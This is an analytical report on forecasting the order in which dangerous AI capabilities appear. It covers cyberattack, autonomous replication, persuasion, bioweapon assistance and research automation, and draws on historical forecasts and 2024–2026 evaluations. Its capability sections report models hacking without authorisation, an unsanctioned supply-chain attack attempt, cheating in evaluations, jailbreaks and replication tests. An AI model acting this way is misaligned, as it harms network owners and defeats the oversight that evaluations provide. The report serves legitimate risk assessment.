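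### The brain emulation roadmap

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* in 2008, without industry backing. A whole brain emulation is a computer model detailed enough to behave as a particular brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three parts: scanning a brain in very fine detail, turning the images into a model, and running the model on a fast enough computer.

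*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) gave estimates for several levels of detail because it was unclear how much a model would need. A simple model of firing brain cells would require about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which a $1 million machine might reach as early as 2019 on the paper's faster trend. A model of individual molecules would have to wait until the 22nd century. The first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test did so in 2022 and cost roughly $600 million. The speed was reached close to the forecast date, but at hundreds of times the forecast price.

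Scanning has advanced from small brains to larger ones, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected. Researchers mapped the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, a fruit fly larva's brain in 2023, and an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. In 2025 they published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, a small fraction of the whole. This order follows from the size of the brains and would have been easy to predict without a roadmap.

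Running a model of the worm's 302 neurons takes very little computing power, and the wiring map is forty years old, but researchers still haven't produced a model that reproduces everything the animal does. A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how the cells change over time. Scientists therefore mapped a fly before they could fully emulate a worm. Sandberg and Bostrom's qualitative warning about the steps specific to emulation has held up better than the dates forecast for computing power. They warned that these steps, such as working out the properties of cells from images, would need the most support because no other market would pay for them.

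### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

The two roadmaps differ in accuracy partly because people used them differently. A new lithography machine is useless without suitable masks and chemicals, so each supplier needs to know when the others will be ready. The chip roadmap gave suppliers a shared date, and their investment to meet it made the date more likely to be right. Everyone could see the schedule, so manufacturers that wanted to get ahead of their rivals also had a clear target to beat, which may help explain why the industry reached the 1994 sizes early.

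The roadmap's success is weak evidence that its writers were good at forecasting, because some of what looks like foresight was coordination. The best evidence that coordination alone could not keep the industry on schedule is chipmaking with extreme ultraviolet light, which arrived more than a decade late even though the industry planned for it and spent heavily on it.

The 1964 space forecasts have the same problem. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the experts agreed closely about events in the next fifteen years, and attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. The United States had already committed to landing on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, so predicting that a flight past the Moon would come before a landing largely meant reading the government's plan. The panel was much less accurate about events that had no funded plan.

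A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. The panel on war's median estimate was a 10% chance of a major war within ten years, and its members estimated how much their favoured policies would reduce that risk. If governments had adopted those policies because of the study, the absence of a war would not have shown that the estimate was too high. Gordon and Helmer listed self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies among the objections to their method.

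Some forecasters don't regard this as a fault. Godet asks what use a forecast is if it does not change policies, and quotes the philosopher Maurice Blondel's view that people prepare the future instead of forecasting it. That attitude is sensible for a planner, but it makes past forecasts nearly impossible to score, because a forecast can count as a success whether or not it came true.

The 1964 weapons panel solved this better by asking separate questions. For many weapons, the experts gave one date assuming governments would carry on as before and another assuming a crash programme. In the last round, they gave a single date that took into account how likely they thought a crash programme was. The first two dates reflect how hard a technology is to develop, and the third adds a guess about what people will choose to do.

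In a few cases the final date was later than both of the earlier ones. Gordon and Helmer thought the experts had probably assumed in the earlier rounds that someone had already decided to build the weapon. The same error led to the forecast of a Moon base in 1984.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Nobody has tracked how accurate cross-impact analysis has been, so its record gives no reason to trust a cross-impact matrix of AI capabilities and no strong reason to dismiss one. The records of the other methods are more useful, but each fits some AI capabilities better than others.

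The most encouraging finding is that computing forecasts were relatively successful, while Albright's panel found at most half of the forecasts correct in fields including health and biotechnology. This fits the suggestion from the benchmark studies that the three computer-based capabilities should be easier to put in order than help with biological weapons. The support is limited, though, because most computing forecasts in the 1960s concerned products that people wanted to buy, and autonomous replication is not sold as a product.

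Wise found that predictions about effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical abilities. This applies most directly to persuasion, where it should be harder to predict whether an AI will change how people vote than whether it will write more convincing arguments than a professional. Forethought's three paths also describe changes in the world, so they should be harder to put in order than test results.

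Short-range forecasts have usually been more accurate than long-range ones, and many questions about AI now concern the next year or two. The shorter range should make these forecasts more accurate, but probably by less than one would expect from the difference in years. Forecasters in the 1960s looked thirty years ahead partly because many technologies took that long to change. AI systems have gone from struggling with school mathematics to proving famous conjectures in about five years, so a two-year forecast about AI may have to cover as much change as a much longer forecast did in other fields.

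The semiconductor record applies mainly to capabilities that developers are deliberately pursuing. Companies that want AI to automate their research can set a date, buy computing power for it and train models on the necessary tasks, so their plans are evidence about when that threshold will be met, just as NASA's plans were evidence about the Moon landing. Developers have no such schedule for autonomous replication or help with biological weapons, and they may try to delay both. For these capabilities, a forecaster could copy the weapons panel and ask for one date if developers do nothing to prevent the capability and another if they try to prevent it.

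Because some events in the 1964 lists never happened, a forecaster who ranks five AI capabilities by median date should also state the probability that each one will still be missing ten years later. Suppose replication has an even chance of arriving by 2028 but a 40% chance of never arriving, perhaps because computing companies learn to block it. Research automation might have a median of 2029 and be almost certain to arrive eventually. The medians put replication first, but research automation would come first in the 40% of cases where replication never arrives. If it also came first in a quarter of the remaining 60%, it would have a 55% chance of coming first despite its later median.

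None of these earlier technologies closely matches AI, so it makes sense to use several of them. fp21 cites an experiment in which forecasters who considered analogies in a structured way were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for those who did not. Their accuracy rose to 60% when they thought of several analogies or had direct experience of the ones they used. Participants avoided the technique when the choice was theirs, because it was hard work.

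## In what order have risk-relevant AI capabilities appeared so far?

By December 2026, AI had met a modest threshold for each of the five capabilities but a demanding one only for cyberattack. It met the modest threshold for help with biological weapons first, in early 2024, and the one for AI research automation last, in October 2026. The order of the other four demanding thresholds is still unknown.

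No agreed set of thresholds covers all five capabilities, so the ones below are based on existing tests. A weak threshold requires an isolated skill or a simplified task, while a strong one requires something closer to the whole job under realistic conditions.

| Capability | Weak threshold | First shown | Strong threshold | First shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Outscores biologists with PhDs on written questions | Early 2024 | Makes novices more successful at real laboratory work in a controlled trial | Not shown |
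| Cyberattack | Completes a task that normally takes over ten years' experience | 2025 | Takes over a well-secured company network without help | By 1 December 2026, in a simulation |
| Autonomous replication | Succeeds more than 60% of the time on simplified tests of the separate steps | Summer 2025 | Sustains copies of itself against ordinary defences | Not shown |
| Persuasion | Shifts opinions more than elite debaters do in a text chat | About November 2025 (published June 2026) | Causes large changes that last for months | Not shown |
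| AI research automation | Chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts | October 2026 | Substantially speeds up a company's AI progress as a whole | Not shown |

### Help with biological weapons

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. AISI's biology test has over 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models scored lower than these experts in 2022, overtook them at the start of 2024, and by 2025 scored up to 60% higher than them.

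Models passed harder written tests over the next eighteen months. In mid-2024, AISI first saw a model beat experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Late that year, it first saw one write feasible laboratory protocols. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs. They still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

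Written advice is dangerous only if someone can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites, found no significant benefit for novices.

AISI reports more positive results from its internal studies, in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help and those who used it more did better. But the heavier users may have done better because they were more diligent, and AISI's summary mentions no comparison group. The randomised trial is stronger evidence, although it doesn't rule out a modest benefit and can't show how much the far more capable models released since mid-2025 would help.

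Companies have to decide on safeguards without waiting for such trials. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as reaching the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in advance. If we accept Anthropic's lower threshold, the capability had appeared by September 2026, which falls between the weak and strong thresholds in the table.

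### Cyberattack

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. In 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. By spring 2026, models often completed expert-level tasks. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports average pass rates on these tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

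These tasks are separate puzzles, whereas an attack on a company requires a long chain of steps. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

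AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The models started with a connected computer but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

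The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the standard Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A routing error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. That error probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

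The lack of defenders matters more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports a 100% success rate on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A network with active defenders would test evasion most directly, so a defended version of Zero Energy might have given a much less one-sided result.

Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", although AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. OpenAI's Critical threshold uses the word "hardened", and AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. A forecaster who had bet on "hardened targets" without defining the term could have won or lost depending on which tester settled the bet.

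A model had already broken into a real company by then. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works in cybersecurity, describes the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as a complete attack that an AI model carried out by itself. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. If the strong threshold were an unaided break-in at a real company, a different model would have met it, in July instead of December.

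### Autonomous replication

AISI has published results over time for 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

Replication requires every step, so a 60% average does not mean that a model could replicate in 60% of attempts. A model with an independent 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The tests were also easier than the real actions, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled environment.

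Newer results cover the later steps, where the 2025 models were weakest. They include Palisade Research's chain of self-copying models and Anthropic's October 2026 finding from simplified tests of GLM-5.2 and stronger models.

Reasonable dates for the weak threshold are therefore summer 2025, when models passed most tests of the separate steps, or 2026, when they first completed the whole process in simplified conditions. Neither result shows a model keeping its copies running while people try to find and remove them.

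### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

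The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 points more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, the AI outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

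Much of the advantage came from speed. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and coached them with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still did 4.1 points worse than the AI. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

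Whether AI has overtaken expert persuaders therefore depends on whether speed counts as part of the ability. A forecast of harm should count it, because a propagandist would usually have no reason to slow the AI down. But if the AI has to pass for a person, the propagandist might have to give up the advantage of speed, since participants found the slower AI more human.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and conversations took about ten minutes, so each canvasser conversation cost about £23 in pay, far more than an AI conversation. AI has arguably already met Karnofsky's threshold, which requires dramatically more effect per dollar than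 professional persuasion. The main reason for doubt is that participants were paid to take part. A real campaign would first have to find people willing to chat for ten minutes, which could cost more than the persuasion itself.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. The table therefore lists the strong threshold as not shown, although a temporary effect could be enough to influence an election a week later.

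### AI research automation

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip.

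For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared a model with the best human attempt. If the human needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The older Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best human attempts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

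The problems came with quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The sample was too small to be sure of the drop, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving. They had an AI look for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and in the human submissions, and it found none in either, so these problems may not have required any.

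An earlier, more impressive-looking result is weaker evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten, and the best AI method beat the best human one in all seven. But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. Their agents ran on Opus 4.8, which had no clear advantage over experts in TasteVal when both had the same computing budget. The agents probably won because they could make so many attempts rather than because they had better judgement.

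AI that does one part of research well may not speed up the whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, concludes that AI had automated some of the company's AI research, but that people were still involved and AI had not significantly accelerated the research from end to end. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A forecaster would therefore count the threshold as met if it was defined as AI writing most of the code, but not if it required AI to work unsupervised.

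In November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His account and the October report's could both be true if AI's help were offsetting the growing difficulty of further progress. The October report is better evidence because it was a formal assessment and its conclusion was less flattering to the company. Anthropic's June data don't establish how much faster its models improve.

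### How the order changes with the threshold

Only the four pairs that include cyberattack have an order on the strong thresholds so far. The weak thresholds also put cyberattack ahead of persuasion and AI research automation, but they put biology ahead of cyberattack, reversing the strong-threshold order. Cyberattack and replication are too close in time to order on the weak thresholds, because AISI gives only the year, 2025, for the first expert-level cyber success.

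Intermediate thresholds show where the disagreement about biology comes from. Five possible thresholds for biology are:

- answering written questions better than experts (early 2024)
- solving problems with experiments better than experts (mid-2024)
- writing feasible protocols (late 2024)
- diagnosing problems from photographs better than experts (mid-2025)
- helping novices succeed in a laboratory trial (not shown)

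For cyberattack, a forecaster could choose the first expert-level task (2025), the weakly defended network (April 2026) or the well-secured one (December 2026). Of the 15 resulting combinations, biology comes first in 11, cyberattack comes first in three, all of which use the laboratory trial, and one is too close to call. So which comes first depends much more on whether good written advice counts as help with biological weapons than on how hard the cyber test is.

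The position of AI research automation in the order can shift even further, depending on how it is defined. In AISI's tests on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models completed fewer than 5% in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. If that counts as the start of research automation, it appeared alongside cyberattack and replication, and before persuasion. A stricter definition, which requires an AI system to run the research loop itself, might put the date at mid-2026. The start-up Recursive announced then that its automated system had set records on three well-defined problems in training AI models and making them faster, as Clark reports in *Import AI 462*. The table uses October 2026, and Google's assessment suggests that this stricter version had not arrived even then.

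The weak thresholds also used different kinds of tests. Biology got the earliest date partly because its test was a written exam, and language models learn mostly from text. The cyber test required a model to carry out a task on a computer, and the persuasion test required it to beat champions in live conversations. If the cyber test had also been a written exam, models might have passed it in 2024 too, and biology's lead would have shrunk or disappeared. The weak column is therefore decent evidence that AI could answer experts' questions before it could do their work, but much poorer evidence that biology is easier for AI than hacking.

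### When a capability appeared and when someone tested for it

Each capability existed by its date in the table and may have existed earlier. For persuasion, the gap between model release and publication was long. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two strongest persuaders according to Clark, came out in August 2025. The September 2026 follow-up implies that most of the conversations about policy took place around November 2025, but the paper did not appear until June 2026. A forecaster would put superhuman persuasion well before the first completed cyber range in April 2026 if going by release dates, but after it if going by publication dates.

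Testing an older model alongside a new one narrows down when a capability appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it, so OpenAI's models must have gained the ability between those two. AISI published other tests of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, so the ability existed at least two months before the December announcement. Another company's model might have been able to solve Zero Energy sooner, since AISI had not yet reported results for those models.

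Some capabilities also take longer to test. AISI can run a new model through a cyber range in a day or two. For a laboratory trial, researchers have to recruit novices, give them time to do the work and analyse what they did. Hong and colleagues published their results on mid-2025 models in February 2026. If a single new model met the strong thresholds for both cyberattack and biology, the cyber result would almost certainly appear first. This difference in speed partly explains cyberattack's lead on the strong thresholds, and nobody can tell how much of that lead would remain if both tests were equally quick.

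Evaluators can also misdate a capability because of how they run the test. AISI has found that giving AI agents more computing power changes which tasks they can solve, so a test that allows little computing power may miss a capability that a determined attacker would find. Cheating can cause the opposite error, because a model that cheats may appear to have a skill it lacks. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs from their results.

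### Ability and inclination

Most of these tests measured what models can do when someone asks them to, sometimes with their safeguards switched off. They don't show how often models would do the same in ordinary use, and a more capable model can do it less often. Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), it refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

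Refusals can therefore delay misuse after a capability has appeared, and they probably delay it most for biology, where companies have put in the most effort. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025. For biological requests, though, the time its experts needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Safeguards are much less effective on models with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best of these models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

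The important question about autonomous replication is whether a model would try it without being asked. AISI's 2025 report defines self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit prompt, but its tests measured whether models could complete the steps when given the task. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

By contrast, AI models have hacked systems without being asked to, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. In an incident at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software or services that other people rely on. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. However, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

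Both findings may be correct, since a model can improve on average and still get worse in one kind of situation. Together they make it hard to say whether models are becoming more inclined to hack without permission. At least some models have clearly shown that inclination. AISI had found no comparable case of replication by the end of 2025, even though models passed the weak thresholds for both capabilities that year.

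## When is it sound to argue that one AI capability must come before another?

An argument that one capability must come before another can make that order certain only if any system that meets the threshold for the later capability must also meet the threshold for the earlier one. Other arguments can at best make the order likely. Several well-known arguments of this kind failed because people assumed that a machine would need the same abilities for a task as a person does.

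### Five kinds of argument

Suppose a forecaster claims that capability A will come before capability B. The table gives five possible reasons, starting with the strongest.

| Reason | Example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| B's threshold includes A's by definition | OpenAI's High cyber level before its Critical level | Only a change in the definitions |
| A is a component of B | Long computer tasks before full automation of AI research | A way to achieve B without A |
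| A is easier than B on a shared scale | Olympiad problems before open research problems in mathematics | A and B don't share a scale, or the forecaster has misjudged their difficulty |
| Developers invest more in A | AI research automation before autonomous replication | The money doesn't produce A, or B arrives as a by-product |
| A would speed up B | AI research automation before help with biological weapons | B arrives first without any help from A |

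The ranking holds only if the premises are true. A component argument with a false premise is weaker than an investment argument with a true one, and forecasters have often been wrong about what a capability requires.

### When one threshold includes the other

In a 2023 post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

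If superhuman general intelligence means outperforming people at every intellectual task, it includes superhuman persuasion. A system could reach both thresholds at once, but it couldn't reach the general one first. On this definition, Altman's prediction could be wrong only about the size of the gap, which he describes as "well before". On a looser definition, such as outperforming people at most intellectual tasks, a system could reach general intelligence first and still be a poor persuader.

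The prediction has held up if the threshold for persuasion is beating elite debaters in a text chat. AI did that by about November 2025, and more than a year later it still falls short of skilled people at some intellectual work, such as directing a long research project.

The prediction is still unsettled under stricter thresholds. Someone who thinks speed shouldn't count would not call the AI superhuman. Another threshold is whether a system can cause large, lasting changes of opinion. If the first system to do so is also superhuman at everything else, "well before" will be wrong for that threshold, though such a test may partly measure how firmly people hold their opinions.

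### When one capability seems to need the other

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that a program that only played chess would never be able to beat every human player. He allowed that some programs might manage it, but thought they would be "programs of general intelligence" and might refuse a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

Hofstadter treated general intelligence as a component of unbeatable chess, which implies that unbeatable chess could not come before general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs that could hold a good conversation about poetry appeared roughly 25 years later. Hofstadter later admitted that he had been wrong.

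In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis described how little Deep Blue understood. It couldn't explain what checkmate was, or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce an extremely good next move, by searching through huge numbers of positions. Hofstadter had left this route out of his argument.

Davis, writing after an earlier match that Kasparov had won, thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where the program was weak and exploited it. Davis expected that a better program might soon overcome even this, but argued that a reasoner capable of such abstraction would still be far more creative and adaptable. That is a reasonable defence of abstraction, but Hofstadter's forecast was still wrong, because it assumed that general intelligence was necessary for winning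 at chess when it was only useful.

Researchers have made similar claims about many other tasks. They call a task "AI-complete" if they think a machine would need full human-level intelligence to do it, and have applied the term to translation and image understanding. The name imitates "NP-complete", a term for a class of problems in computer science. Each of these problems can provably be converted into any of the others, so a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for all. Nobody has found a similar way to convert a good translation program into one that can do everything a person can. Software could translate well and recognise objects in photographs long before it could do most human work.

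A component argument is more reliable when it depends on the task itself than when it depends on how people do it. For example, no model can run on a new machine until its weights are there, however they are copied. People need general intelligence to play chess, but that doesn't show that a machine does.

### When one capability looks harder

Chess also misled people because it looked harder than it was. Few people play it well, so it seemed to be one of the hardest skills, above everyday ones such as recognising a cat. For computers, recognising a cat was harder. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that formal reasoning is easy for computers but perception and movement are hard.

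*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) offers an evolutionary explanation. Animals have needed to see and move for a very long time, so natural selection has given the brain excellent methods for both. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have improved it much. But people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Seeing and walking feel easy because nearly everyone does them well, while chess and mathematics feel hard because ability varies widely.

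Erdil turned this into a forecasting rule that AI should automate a task sooner the larger the gap between an average person and the best people after the same amount of training. He also expected AI to automate a task sooner if developers could train it on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, including AI research, before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

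#### The mathematics of 2026

A test came in mathematics on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture concerns optimisation problems, where the aim is to find the best of many solutions. The conjecture implies that, for a whole range of these problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than a standard method can guarantee, so a fast way to find one is unlikely to exist.

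Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code" for it. Most of the other results weren't just lucky counterexamples either. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that only 21% of the 372 were counterexamples. Full solutions made up 63% of the results, and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly valued at $100 to $1,000.

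Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) points out that AI's headline achievement in mathematics in mid-2025 had been a gold medal in a contest for high-school students.

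Yet people were still doing much of the ordinary work. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) compared American companies by how closely their share prices moved with the use of AI agents. A company with one standard deviation more of this exposure had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. The slowdown was mainly in non-senior jobs, and the effect on senior jobs was not statistically significant. These effects are noticeable but far smaller than one would expect if AI could already replace most employees.

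Slow adoption could explain some of that, since employers may not yet use everything AI can do. OpenAI has less reason to adopt AI slowly, so its own experience is better evidence of what AI can do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Those figures are from November, the month after OpenAI released the mathematical results. Solving famous open problems evidently didn't require the ability to do all of an engineer's job.

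#### Is Moravec's paradox a reliable guide?

Mathematics and programming support Erdil's prediction, but *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that the paradox has no predictive power. Many tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are easy for both people and computers, and others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both. Researchers find these uninteresting and mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and computer difficulty look like opposites. Nobody has tested this on a fair sample of tasks.

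The essay suggests that it matters more whether a task has fixed rules and quick, accurate feedback. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn from each result, but nobody can mark millions of legal arguments. Mathematics fits this account well because a proof checker gives a definite answer. But the essay also calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, a claim the 2026 proofs have refuted for mathematics.

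Both explanations predict early success in mathematics, so the proofs don't show which is better. Law would be a more useful test. It requires little physical skill and the best lawyers are much better than average ones, so Erdil's rule suggests early automation, while the lack of quick feedback suggests late automation. Among the dangerous capabilities, cyberattack fits the feedback explanation because an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked. Persuasion fits it less well. Opinions are slow and expensive to measure, yet AI outperformed elite debaters before it could take over a well-secured network.

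Neither account justifies assuming that a hard task will stay hard. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning brought rapid progress in 2012 and 2013. The main scientific ideas behind that breakthrough had existed since the 1980s.

#### Warnings before superintelligence

Some claims about difficulty have been more accurate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that warning signs would come before an AI takeover. The warning signs they imagined included AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, and AI solving famous mathematical problems. By September 2026, Aaronson thought these signs had appeared, and no superintelligence had taken over.

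This order was fairly safe to predict because it put limited feats before an extreme one. It held even though the order of the individual feats surprised many people. But the prediction didn't include an estimate of how long the warnings would last. Aaronson also complains that people who once promised to take such signs seriously now ask for more of them.

### Will AI automate ordinary work or research first?

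The most important dispute about order is whether AI will automate much of the economy before it automates research. In a common account, AI automates AI research first, improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, and then works out how to build robots as good as human workers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* contrasts this account with the work of most economists who study AI, who leave out self-improvement.

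The expected speed-up can't show that research automation will come first, because the speed-up begins only after research has been automated. People who expect this order need another argument, and the best one is that AI companies are working hard to automate research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

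#### The argument from money

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses an investment argument to reach the opposite conclusion. It estimates that research and development (R&D) contributed about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 (0.4 of 1.9 percentage points a year). The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. A company selling AI should therefore earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating R&D. Epoch AI adds that companies often capture little of the value of their own research.

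This argument is good for most research but weaker for AI research. A company that uses AI to improve its own models can keep much of the benefit, at least until its competitors catch up. It can also start without finding a customer. And it doesn't have to choose between using a model itself and selling it, since a better coding agent is useful both to its own researchers and to the businesses that buy it.

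#### The argument from breadth

Epoch AI also argues that research takes more kinds of ability than people assume. It examined 14 tasks that an American database of occupations lists for medical scientists, and judged that an AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The rest required work such as handling tissue samples, using laboratory equipment or directing studies. Epoch AI expects that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have automated a large share of more routine jobs.

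The example is convincing for medicine, where researchers prepare tissue samples, but as Karnofsky argued, little of AI researchers' work requires a physical presence. Epoch AI's point about long, messy projects does apply to them, though. Fortune (2026) reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours required a person to step in at least once. People also continued to set the company's research priorities.

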